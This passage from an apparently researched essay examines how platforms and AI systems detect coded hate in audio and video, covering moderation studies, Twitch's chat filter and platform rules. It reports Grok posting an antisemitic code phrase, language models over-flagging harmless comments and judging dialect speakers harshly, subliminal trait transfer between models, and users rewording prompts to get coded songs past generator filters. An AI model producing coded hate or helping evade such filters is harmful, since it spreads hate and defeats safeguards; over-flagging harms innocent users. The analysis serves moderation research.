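| Baidu | Chinese | 35.1% |
| Tencent | Chinese | 51.1% |

People had little trouble recognizing the same clips as toxic. Three annotators rated how clearly toxic a sample of 2,000 clips was, and the average rating was 4.91 out of 5.

The table leaves out clips that a system missed before they were altered. Gladia, for example, flagged only 79 of the 100 original abusive clips. Tencent's figure covers only pornography and spam, because the company offered no detection of insults. The results also varied greatly with the type of alteration. Gladia missed none of the clips altered in the least effective way and about 97 percent of the pornographic clips altered in the most effective way. The averages therefore don't measure how many disguised clips get through in practice, which depends on the alterations users choose.

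The companies do not publish how their systems work, but Wang and colleagues infer from the systems' responses that most transcribe the audio and then check the text. An alteration could therefore succeed just by confusing the speech recogniser.

Retraining greatly reduced misses. Wang and colleagues could not retrain the commercial systems, so they retrained an open model from the games platform Roblox on some of the altered clips. Averaged over 12 kinds of alteration, its miss rate fell from about 50 to 7 percent for insults and from 63 to 7 percent for pornography. False alarms on harmless clips rose from about 1 to 3 percent. These figures come from small groups, often of 20 clips, and the model had seen the same kinds of alteration in training, so a new kind might still get past it.

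The clips in this test are closer to algospeak than to dog whistles. The model can learn to ignore the alteration because the offensive words are still there. To detect an unaltered dog whistle, the model would have to learn its second meaning.

### Analysing tone and background sound

Analysing the audio itself can recover some of what a transcript leaves out. In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) assembled 32,561 English speech clips, including 6,728 they labelled toxic only because of the speaker's delivery. They then tested whether models could tell when delivery was a source of the toxicity. GPT-4o Audio had an F1 score of 0.3 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.6, while a model the researchers had trained for the task scored 83.3.

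The two general models are no longer current, and the trained model had the advantage of having learned from similar clips. Many of the clips came from a speech synthesiser whose character voices the researchers had chosen to sound toxic, so the model may partly have learned to recognise those voices. On a separate dataset, where the toxicity came from the words, the trained model led GPT-4o Audio by only 55.8 to 54.3.

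The clips that were toxic only because of how they were spoken were sarcastic, frightening or sexual. Ba and colleagues found no consistent pattern of delivery for other kinds of harm, including discrimination, so their results do not show whether a model could recognise someone mocking an ethnic group with a fake accent.

*Beyond the Explicit* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepHarm-VL, a system for short videos that uses sound in more detail. An audio model writes a transcript and separate descriptions of the emotional tone and background sounds. A second model takes these texts together with 60 still images from the video. It first chooses a likely category of harm, then checks the video against detailed criteria for that category.

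They tested the system on DeepHarm-7K, a collection of 7,110 videos from Chinese and international platforms, 3,190 of them harmful. The categories include discrimination and "value-oriented misleading content", which promotes harmful values, often without saying so openly. Li and colleagues treat this second category as the main test of implicit harm. To measure what the sound descriptions added, they removed them and kept the transcript. These are the F1 scores out of 100:

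| Version | Average of all five categories | Discrimination | Misleading values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.0 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| Without emotional tone | 71.3 | 70.8 | 50.1 |
| Without background sounds | 72.9 | 75.5 | 50.7 |
| Without either | 68.5 | 65.9 | 48.9 |

The two sound descriptions together raised the score for discrimination by 15 points, so the transcripts and images evidently lacked some useful information. The gain was smaller for misleading values. The full system detected only 73 of the 172 test videos in that category (42 percent recall), compared with 27 for the same video model without the DeepHarm-VL method.

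Misleading values also differ from coded hate. One video treats pregnancy as a reason to avoid responsibility and makes abandoning a partner seem normal. Viewers can understand this from the speech, text and pictures without knowing a group's code. Li and colleagues trained the component that describes background sounds on only 300 clips, all related to sex or violence, so this training did not prepare it to recognise politically significant songs.

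*ImpliHateVid* (Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject because its definition of implicit hate includes coded language. The researchers collected 2,009 English videos from BitChute and Odysee, two alternatives to YouTube, and labelled 509 as implicit hate, 500 as explicit hate and 1,000 as neither. Their system converts the sound, transcript and images into lists of numbers, then learns which combinations go with each label, so it doesn't have to describe the sound in words first.

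On implicit hate, the system had an F1 score of 30.4 with text alone, 30.8 with images alone, 45.8 with sound alone and 66.1 with all three. Sound looks like the most useful single input, but adding either text or images to it lowered the score to below 38, so it is hard to say how much of the 66.1 came from sound. The full system also found only 49 percent of the explicit hate videos, compared with 74 percent for the text version, so it may have improved on implicit hate partly by missing more explicit hate.

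The sound input contained the speaker's voice and words, and any music. If the same people appeared in both the training and test videos, the system could have learned to recognise their voices instead of anything hateful in the sound.

The transcripts may also have made text look less useful than it is. Using only the text, GPT-4o found 4 percent of the implicit hate videos, which Rehman and colleagues blame on noisy transcripts. It also found only 10 percent of the explicit ones, so hidden meanings were probably not the main problem.

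### A tune with a history

Even if every step worked perfectly on the imaginary video, the results would not reveal the second meaning that people gave the tune by singing a slogan to it. The fingerprint would match "L'amour toujours", the transcript would contain every word the man said, and the sound description would report cheerful dance music.

Better audio analysis should help more with some of Huether's other examples. A system that described the music could detect the comic "oom-pah" rhythm under the Muslim candidate's serious answer. One that compared sound and pictures might connect the song from *Fiddler on the Roof* with the enlarged noses, if it had learned the stereotype.

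A platform could also supply the history separately. After identifying "L'amour toujours" by its audio fingerprint, it could use a language model trained on news coverage of Sylt to link the song to far-right groups. This would work only for codes that someone had written about, and the system would still need evidence about the particular speaker.

None of these studies tests whether a system recognises sonic dog whistles. Li and colleagues have no category for tunes with a coded history, and Rehman and colleagues do not report separate results for music. A suitable test would include coded and innocent videos that use the same tune, as well as videos with similar tunes that have no coded history. It would score the system separately on naming the tune, explaining its second meaning and deciding whether the video uses that meaning. A system that failed to name the tune would need better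 audio matching, but this would not help a system that named the tune and described it only as a love song.

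## The cost of flagging innocent uses

A system that had learned the far-right meaning of "L'amour toujours" would still have to avoid flagging people who play the song because they like it. If coded uses are rare enough, most of the uses it flags will be innocent, even if it seldom mistakes an innocent use for a coded one.

### When coded uses are rare

Suppose people use a phrase 10,000 times, and a detector flags 90 percent of the coded uses and 5 percent of the innocent ones. If 1 percent of the uses are coded, it flags 90 of the 100 coded uses and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so about 15 percent of its flags are correct. If 20 percent are coded, the same detector flags 1,800 coded uses and 400 innocent ones, and about 82 percent of its flags are correct.

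In general, if *p* is the share of uses that are coded, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

| Share of uses that are coded | Coded uses flagged | Innocent uses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

The number of innocent people affected changes little from row to row, but the amount of hate the platform finds changes greatly. To reach 82 percent precision when only 1 percent of uses are coded, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

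A code's ordinary use therefore protects it without any effort from the group that uses it as a code. If a phrase becomes ten times as popular with innocent users while that group stays the same size, the detector still finds 90 coded uses but now flags 4,950 innocent ones. Users also appeal and complain about the extra false alarms, which gives the platform a reason to drop the rule. The antisemitic code "Federal Reserve" is protected in this way, unlike an invented word such as "tallcel", which has no ordinary use.

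### An audit of Twitch's chat filter

In this example, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent for every innocent use, but real rates depend heavily on which harmless messages a filter receives. Shukla, Chong and colleagues measured this in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) for AutoMod, a machine-learning filter for text chat on the live-streaming platform Twitch. They did not test moderation of sound or video.

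The researchers set up streaming channels that nobody else could see. One bot posted messages in the chat, another recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod blocked and its reasons. They sent around 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025, drawing on more than 107,000 comments from four research collections. These are the results with the filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting:

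| Collection | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real comments) | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool hate classifiers) | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written implicit hate) | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real implicit hate) | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

Implicit hate includes stereotypes and insinuations as well as coded language, so AutoMod's recall on dog whistles alone could be higher or lower than its recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus. If 100 of 10,000 messages in an ordinary chat were implicitly hateful, and AutoMod made errors at the same rates as on that corpus, it would block about 6 of the hateful messages and nearly 300 harmless ones.

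AutoMod evidently relies on slurs to detect offensive messages. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the ordinary name of the target group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

Researchers testing Twitch's AutoMod had GPT-4o write harmless sentences using 20 sensitive expressions that were not slurs, for example to educate people or express pride. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest one. Twitch's guidelines allow people to use otherwise forbidden words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" if the intention is clear.

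The test sentences were written around 20 sensitive expressions and are not typical of Twitch chat, so AutoMod blocks far less than 98.5 percent of harmless messages overall. For dog whistles, this test is more relevant than one using general conversation, because every innocent use of a coded phrase contains the phrase. A low false-alarm rate on general conversation doesn't show that a company's filter can handle innocent uses of the phrases on its list.

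Shukla and colleagues conclude that AutoMod ignores the rest of the conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when they sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. This test gives only limited support for their conclusion, because the harmless messages came from the same general collection and had no particular connection to the hateful ones. A filter that did consider context might have had no reason to change its decisions.

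AutoMod blocked all 50 sensitive expressions in a test set when they were spelled normally, but only 4 percent after some kinds of changes to their spelling. It can therefore block someone who uses a sensitive word for a good reason and let through someone who disguises it to insult people. A streamer can tell AutoMod to allow a particular word, but that also allows hateful uses of it.

### False alarms from language models

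Language models did better than AutoMod when Shukla and colleagues gave them Twitch's guidelines, but they also flag harmless comments. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected about 78,000 comments that human annotators had not marked as toxic, offensive or hateful, and asked GPT-4o whether each one was toxic.

GPT-4o was more likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained an offensive word, yet roughly half of its false alarms were on comments with no offensive words. This is partly another effect of base rates. The collection had more than five times as many of these comments, so even a much lower error rate on them produced about as many false alarms.

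To find out what else caused false alarms, Wang and colleagues took harmless comments of fewer than ten words and prompted three models to describe who might have written each one and in what situation. When a model had wrongly flagged a comment, its description was more likely to involve debate, conspiracy theories or politics than when it had correctly not flagged one. These descriptions came after the decisions and may not explain them. But the false-alarm rate also changed when the researchers put cues about a topic before the comments, which is better evidence that these associations matter.

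The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are old, and larger models generally raised fewer false alarms than smaller ones from the same companies. But the lack of context is likely to remain a problem for newer models. A platform that sends a language model only the transcript of a ten-second clip gives it about as little context as one of these short comments does.

### Protest songs and codes for self-protection

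People who talk or sing about politics may therefore face more false alarms than people who talk about cooking. In May 2021 a TikTok user posted a song of solidarity with Palestinians in the style of a sea shanty. The video went viral after 7 October 2023, and TikTok removed its sound. Huether calls this algorithmic censorship of a peaceful protest. She may be right, but TikTok's reason is unknown. A classifier could have flagged the song, users could have reported it, or someone could have claimed copyright.

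In September 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions, ruled that three Facebook posts containing the slogan "from the river to the sea" did not break the rules. The slogan refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean. According to Axios' *Meta oversight board rules pro-Palestinian phrase not hate speech violation* (2024), the board found signs of solidarity with Palestinians in the posts and no call for violence or exclusion. The Washington Times (2024) reports that some members disagreed, arguing that because the phrase appears in Hamas's 2017 charter, Meta should presume that anyone who uses it is glorifying the group.

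The presumption would catch more of the posts that praise Hamas, because its supporters could no longer hide behind other people's use of the slogan. But it would also penalise everyone who uses the slogan to support Palestinian rights. The fewer users who mean to praise Hamas, the worse this trade-off becomes, and the three posts don't show how many do.

Some people use codes because plain words would get them into trouble. According to the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*, journalists at DW use algospeak on TikTok because the platform may flag a video about extremism or drug policy almost immediately. They mostly use symbols, numbers and asterisks, and avoid substitute words, which may be specific to one language or group. The article's example of a substitute is "accountant" for a sex worker, which has the structure of a dog whistle but is not hateful.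 If a platform treated the word as suspicious, it would cause problems for both sex workers and accountants.

Gay people and dissidents also use covert signals to find each other. A method that looks for messages insiders and outsiders understand differently would find their codes as well as those of white supremacists. This could harm innocent users even if the platform left every post online, because a list of the accounts that use a dissident code would help the government the dissidents are hiding from.

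### Rules on coded content

TikTok bans hate groups' coded messages, including audio trends. It allows what its hate-speech guidelines call "stereotypes, generalizations, insinuations" that may demean a protected group, but restricts them to adults and keeps them out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations. A coded clip could fall under either rule, depending on whether a moderator sees a hate group's signal or a crude joke.

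The guidelines also allow people to reclaim a slur that others use against them, for example in a song. A moderator can't apply this exception from a transcript alone, because the same lyrics may be acceptable from one singer and not from another. Under another rule, users who quote a hateful person in a way that seems neutral have to make clear that they don't mean to promote him.

TikTok may block a hashtag or search term that has become "overwhelmingly associated" with rule-breaking content. This is close to a rule about base rates, since it spares expressions that most people use innocently. But blocking a search term doesn't remove the accounts that use it. Geboers and Bösch found an active account with 19,000 followers that had a blocked phrase as its name.

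Mistaken removals can also get a user banned. When TikTok removes a video, it gives the account a strike that expires after 90 days, and it bans accounts that collect too many strikes. TikTok (2025) reported removing more than 6.5 million videos in the first half of that year under its rules on violent and hateful organisations. If 1 percent of those removals were mistakes, TikTok wrongly removed more than 65,000 videos.

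Meta has rules for symbols that take innocent uses into account more directly. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, a decision from June 2025, describes three lists:

1. A very short list of notorious symbols that banned groups use "routinely and heavily". Meta treats them as violations in routine moderation.
2. A much longer list of symbols that people mostly use in connection with a banned group or ideology. Meta also treats these as violations in routine moderation, with exceptions such as political discussion.
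3. A very short list of symbols that also have common innocent uses. Specialists judge these individually, and Meta generally removes them only if the context points to a banned ideology.

The Odal rune, an ancient letter appropriated by the Nazis, is on the list of symbols with common innocent uses. Meta removed an Instagram post that combined the rune with a swastika necklace, a picture of an assault rifle and a white supremacist slogan. It left up a drawing of the rune wrapped around a sword, posted with a neutral account of the letter's history. The Oversight Board agreed with both decisions and added that the sword, as the only sign of violence, was not enough to break the rules.

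If Meta sorted sounds in the same way, "L'amour toujours" would presumably go on the list with the rune, and a song with lyrics about killing immigrants would go on one of the other two. When even the specialists find no caption or context, Meta removes the symbol as an unclear reference, though without a strike. People seldom explain why they chose a song, so applying this default to sounds would affect many innocent users.

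The board worried that Meta was already removing too many innocent references to symbols. Meta had never completed a full audit of either short list. The board asked for regular audits and for a system that raises an alarm when a symbol leads to many wrongful removals. In its reply, *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta agreed only to assess whether audits were feasible. It said it already had a system that detects when an item in its banks of prohibited images and videos starts to match a lot of acceptable content, so that staff can reconsider the item. The same method could quickly expose a mistake about a club hit, but it might not help the few innocent users of an obscure song, because they would never produce a noticeable spike in matches.

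Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a clear and specific reason for removing a post or reducing its visibility. With coded content, someone who used the code deliberately can learn from that reason which code the platform has discovered. Meta has refused to publish its full list of banned organisations partly because doing so could help people evade enforcement. But if the platform gives only "hate speech" as the reason, somebody who chose a song for its beat can't tell what to dispute.

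A language model may not be able to give a better reason. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT models to justify their false alarms, the answers were generic. In one, the only reason given for calling "Can you read?" toxic was that the writer probably meant to belittle someone. Outsiders can't count the mistaken removals, because the reasons TikTok publishes don't identify the posts.

### Removal, recommendation, review and account history

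The choice of remedy affects innocent users as much as the quality of the detector does. The table covers the same 10,000 uses, of which 100 are coded. The assumptions are that human reviewers uphold 90 percent of correct flags and 10 percent of false ones, and that 400 of the uses, including 80 of the coded ones, come from accounts with other signs of extremism.

| Remedy | Coded uses removed | Innocent uses removed |
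|---|---|---|
| Remove every use | 100 | 9,900 |
| Remove whatever the detector flags | 90 | 495 |
| Have people review the flags first | 81 | about 50 |
| Remove flagged uses only from suspicious accounts | 72 | 16 |

Removing every use of a sound protects privacy best because it requires no information about anyone, but it also harms innocent users far more than any other option. It makes sense only if almost nobody uses the sound innocently.

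Instead of removing the 585 flagged posts, a platform could stop recommending them. A minority of the Oversight Board preferred this for a post about Slavic pride that the majority wanted removed. Limiting recommendations requires no more personal data than removal does, and innocent users keep their posts. But they may not find out that their posts are no longer recommended. TikTok lets people see why a video is ineligible for the feed, and appeal, but only through a menu that they have to switch on. An innocent user may conclude that nobody liked the video. Hateful posts also stay available to people who search for them, as Geboers and Bösch found with the two far-right songs.

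In this example, human review removes about a tenth as many innocent posts as automatic removal, but staff have to examine 585 posts to confirm 81 coded ones. The reviewers also have to know the code. ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, points out that TikTok's moderators are not experts on extremism and depend on the company's policy teams to tell them about new dog whistles. A reviewer who didn't know the code might clear all 90 coded posts along with the innocent ones. Human review also lets more people see the posts, which matters more for a video meant for friends than for a public one.

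Account history spares the largest number of innocent users here because it raises the share of coded uses among the posts under suspicion from 1 to 20 percent. It also intrudes most on privacy, since the platform must infer people's politics. TikTok already considers behaviour outside the platform when it suspects that a violent or hateful organisation or individual runs an account. The 16 innocent posts could include some by researchers or anti-fascists, whose accounts contain extremist material because they oppose it. The 20 coded uses from accounts without a suspicious history would all get through, so a user could avoid detection by opening a new account.

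A platform can limit the intrusion by running the detector first. It would then check the accounts behind 585 flagged posts instead of all 10,000, and remove the same posts. It could check even fewer accounts by first looking at the rest of each flagged post. The Oversight Board's reasons for treating the two runes differently all came from the pictures and captions, so nobody needed to search the users' histories.

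## Why AI systems are neither insiders nor outsiders

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted an attack on someone it had identified from a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg". It accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, then wrote of her surname, "Every damn time, as they say." PolitiFact links the phrase to an antisemitic meme that people sometimes post in response to Jewish surnames. CBS News reported that when users asked Grok to clarify, it called the phrase a "cheeky nod" to that meme and wrote that people with such names kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism.

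Most out-group listeners would not have known the phrase. An in-group speaker would have known it but, when challenged, would probably have claimed that it meant nothing. Grok could decode the phrase and revealed its meaning. Its criticism also apparently treated the target as a real activist, although PolitiFact says the account under that name belonged to a troll.

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, language models explained dog whistles much better than online workers did, although dog-whistle research first suggested that a moderation system would interpret coded messages as an out-group listener does. A large model's training data may include both extremists' posts and the articles that expose their codes. The model can still miss a coded use because it lacks information about the speaker, the setting, or recent events.

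### Four gaps

A model does not belong to the in-group. It may also not know a code that an in-group listener knows, because the code is newer than the model's training data or because the developer removed the texts that used or explained it. Even if the model knows the code, it may receive too little context when it judges a clip.

If a group adopts a code after a model's training ends, the model can only guess at the second meaning. Researchers know little about how quickly this makes a system worse. De Kock and colleagues used forum posts from 2018 to 2024 but did not test the effect of time. They warn that their annotators may have been more familiar with recent language.

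Supplying information can fill this gap. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models lacked that knowledge but could use it when it was included in a prompt. A definition of a new code should help similarly, as example posts helped Llama 3.3 define incel terms.

The source of the information probably matters. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a system that looks up relevant labelled examples and adds them to the prompt. Without any retraining, it detected implicit hate better than other methods that use only a few examples. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that combining context written by a language model with information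 about emotion improved an older type of classifier only marginally. The two systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but a person who labels an example can explain a code that a language model has not encountered and so can't explain.

Someone has to notice a code before the system can be updated, so there will always be some delay. But two of the Swedish codes grew more intense on Flashback months before they did on Familjeliv, the milder forum, so a Familjeliv moderator who watched Flashback could have updated the system in the meantime.

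Removing harmful text before training can leave a model without the information it needs to interpret old codes as well. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), most toxicity filters for training data block particular web addresses, remove documents that contain listed words, or use a classifier. These methods probably affect coded language differently. Blocking an extremist forum removes the posts that show how its members use a code. A word list keeps a coded post that contains no slurs, but it may remove an article that quotes slurs to explain the code. A classifier may keep the posts in which the code hides the hatred. A model could therefore learn to repeat a coded phrase without being trained on any text that explains it.

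The effect on open and implicit hate is clearer. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of either of two large collections made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, up to a quarter of the training data. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity in ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written hate that Shukla and colleagues also used on Twitch. The added posts made the models more toxic, but also made the toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. ToxiGen covers implicit hate in general, so the improvement may have had little to do with codes.

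O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. If they are right, filtering would affect some dog whistles more than others. Few documents contain the coded meaning of an arbitrary substitute for a slur, whereas the stereotype behind "inner city" appears in much ordinary writing. A filtered model could therefore learn the stereotype without learning what the code word means. A definition in the prompt would supply the missing meaning, as it would for a new code word.

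Even a model that has learned every code can have too little context to judge a post. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that systems have usually judged each post in isolation. It distinguishes background knowledge about the world from the surrounding conversation, such as the replies to a post. Retraining can improve a model's background knowledge, but it will not supply the comments under a particular video.

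Mendelsohn and colleagues argue that a dog whistle's meaning can't be determined from its form alone, and their glossary records the speaker, situation and date for its examples. The rest of the sentence doesn't always make the meaning clear either. De Kock and colleagues point out that extremists also use their special vocabulary when discussing harmless subjects, to show that they belong to the group.

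A platform can supply some of the missing context from comments, other videos that use the same sound and the account's history. A music generator usually has much less to draw on. Some of the context may also not exist yet, and the only remedy is to check again later. A check before publication can't include the comments that listeners write afterwards, and no check in 1999 could have connected "L'amour toujours" with a slogan that people attached to it more than twenty years later.

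A model cannot become a member of the group, however much information it has, but this hardly matters for detection. Anna could judge the speaker on her podcast without being an extremist, because she relied on how often extremists and other people used the term and how many extremists she expected to hear. De Kock and colleagues' annotators were doctoral researchers who specialised in the two forums' rhetoric. In a trial, they and one of the paper's authors labelled 50 words per forum as in-group language or not. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76 and 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Outsiders can evidently learn to make these judgements consistently, though no forum members checked whether the labels were right.

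Membership helps people learn a group's codes mainly because members can read private chats, hear new codes early, and have other members correct their mistakes. An undercover researcher can learn the same things without sharing the group's beliefs, then pass them on to a model.

Group membership does matter when researchers need to know how a group reacts. Van der Does and colleagues identified covert tweets by comparing the reactions of raters from both political camps. A model prompted to answer as a Republican or a Democrat could not simply replace those raters, because someone would have to check its answers against real people's. Real people's reactions are also needed to study Saul's covert dog whistles, which influence people who do not notice them. A model could learn from published experiments that the Horton ad worked on resentful voters, but its reaction to a new ad would be weak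 evidence of how those voters would react.

### Reactions to dialect

A model that belongs to no group can still react to how a group talks. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers' characters. They gave 12 language models, the latest being GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like. In one version, each of 2,019 African American English tweets had a standard English translation, so each pair differed in dialect but not in meaning. The prompts never mentioned race.

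The models associated African American English with adjectives that were more negative, on average, than the ones Americans chose for African Americans in studies going back to 1933. But when the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive. The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases for users of African American English and 22.8 percent for users of standard English.

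Larger models understood African American English better but were no less prejudiced against its speakers. Training with human feedback improved what models said about African Americans without clearly changing their reaction to the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers know about open racism and remove it, but the usual training process does not remove covert racism.

The models evidently inferred something about the speaker from language alone, much as a listener in McCready's account infers a persona from someone's choice of words. Their open statements about the same group gave no sign of this. But African American English is not a dog whistle. Its speakers were not hiding a message, so the models were applying a prejudice rather than recovering a second meaning. A classifier that makes such inferences might recognise an extremist, but it might also penalise someone for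 their dialect.

The models in that study are old, and newer ones can react differently. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, on race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity, while others only imitated African American English or Singaporean English. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the prompt was in dialect. Their answers to dialect prompts also tended to be more negative about sensitive subjects. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models react too strongly to explicit identity words. However, they used short artificial instructions instead of real users' messages, so the models may have reacted partly to the chatty tone.

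Haq and Saldías also review studies in which harm classifiers disproportionately flagged African American English and filters removed it from training data, where it makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major collections. So the same dialect can make a chatbot more permissive and a classifier stricter.

Models can also influence each other through data that looks meaningless to people. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a teacher model with a preference, such as a love of owls, writes sequences of numbers and a student model trained on them acquires the preference. It works best if both start as the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found a much weaker effect between models that started with different weights and read their training data in a different order. Among students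 that exceeded every control, the probability of naming the teacher's animal typically rose by less than 1 percentage point, compared with 35 points when teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar weakening between model families when the trait passes through a judge's scores instead of number sequences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to a common technique that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this because other ways of restricting training also strengthen the effect. Subliminal learning has only a limited likeness to a message for an in-group, even though it mainly affects related models. People in an in-group can recognise their code in a single remark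 and explain it to an outsider, whereas the student's behaviour changes only after training on thousands of examples, and it shares internal weights with the teacher rather than a history or a cause.

### Who is speaking when a generator uses a code

If a user knows a code and asks a generator for a song that contains it, the user is dog-whistling and the generator is an instrument, like a printing press. It is harder to say who is speaking when the generator adds the coded phrase and the user doesn't recognise it.

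Some philosophers hold that meaning requires intentions that a language model does not have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) conclude in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no literal meaning. Tiehen argues that language models can't perform speech acts, which are acts done with words, such as promising or ordering. In his view, a speech act requires a particular kind of communicative intention, which a speaker can have only with some understanding of other minds. He says language models lack this understanding because they cannot learn how causes work.

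On either view, a generator can't dog-whistle if dog-whistling means insinuating something, as Camp thinks Bush did with *Dred Scott*. But neo-Nazis could still recognise a coded phrase in the song and share it, so a platform would have the same problem even if nobody counts as having said anything.

A model's words may get their meaning from someone else's intention. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* discusses two versions of this idea, both about names rather than codes. Steffen Koch argues that a name in a model's answer refers to a person because a chain of communication links it to the people who used it in the training data. The article itself argues that the meaning comes from the intentions of the model's designers.

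The two versions could give different answers about dog whistles. A chain leading back to antisemites who used a phrase as a code could carry the coded meaning, though other chains might lead back to people who used the phrase innocently. Most designers want a chatbot to be useful and don't want to signal to antisemites, so their intentions would support only the ordinary meaning.

Grok shows how hard it can be to identify the relevant intention. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of users, which it said had made Grok stick to earlier posts in a thread, however unsavoury. The company had therefore intended some imitation, but presumably not of this kind. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the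 American Immigration Council, who said Grok had already used the phrase hundreds of times. A user may have written it first in some of those threads, but Grok may have introduced the code in others without anyone asking for it.

An audience-based answer doesn't require finding an intention. Khoo's theory focuses on what listeners conclude, and Saul allows for unintentional dog whistles. Grok doesn't quite fit Saul's examples, because it could explain the phrase when asked, while the speakers in those examples did not know the code. In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) take a middle position, arguing that machines can communicate through what they call "verbal signaling" and can perform full speech acts under certain conditions.

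Defining a dog whistle by how its audience interprets it can include too much. If any neo-Nazi's private association were enough, a couple who danced to "L'amour toujours" at their wedding would be dog-whistling. It is more reasonable to require that the expression have an established coded use and that the people likely to hear it in that setting would understand it that way.

This test suits decisions about what a generator should produce or a platform should host, including cases where neither the user nor the model has a hateful intention. The user's intention matters more when a company decides whether to punish them. A generator could refuse a coded line and offer to rewrite it without accusing the user, but the company would need evidence that the user knew the code before banning the account.

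### How a filter differs from a public

The signalling models describe a speaker who faces an audience and pays for every listener he offends. A filter is a different kind of obstacle, partly because people can try again. If each new wording had a 10 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* wordings succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.1)^k

which is 65 percent after 10 attempts and 88 percent after 20. Real attempts are not independent. A user who learns from refusals will do better than this, and one who keeps repeating the same mistake will do worse. A politician has no such opportunity to test 20 versions of a remark on the same voters, who would remember the first 19. A provider can make experiments costly by counting failed attempts against the user, as ElevenLabs does, but the user may be able to open another account.

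A dog whistle works because people in the same audience understand the same words differently. A filter that examines only the text applies one rule to everyone, so a user who finds wording that passes can share it with thousands of others. But another system may apply a different rule. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares filters for training data with "guardrail" models, which check a chatbot's inputs or outputs. All the filters accepted an advertisement for cannabis sweets, while two guardrail models classified it as unsafe and a third classified it as controversial. Similar differences could explain why 4chan users who failed with one music generator often succeeded with another.

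Mendelberg thought codes helped politicians because white voters would reject a message they recognised as racist. A user who only wants to get past a filter doesn't have to make the message acceptable to anyone, or even understandable to a stranger, so they could use respelt slurs and gibberish. Natural-sounding dog whistles should be most useful for songs that have to pass a filter and also seem innocent to listeners, such as songs meant for the charts.

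### Deniability when software decides

A classifier scores a transcript before the speaker has a chance to deny a hateful meaning. But the innocent uses of a phrase that make a denial believable can still protect the speaker. People believe a politician who says that "inner city" only meant a part of town because so many others use the phrase that way, and a platform that blocked the phrase would block those people too.

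Denials become useful again when a user appeals to a human reviewer. They may also influence a language model instructed to consider the purpose of a request. The Suno user supplied an innocent explanation in advance by presenting a white supremacist slogan as the name of a product.

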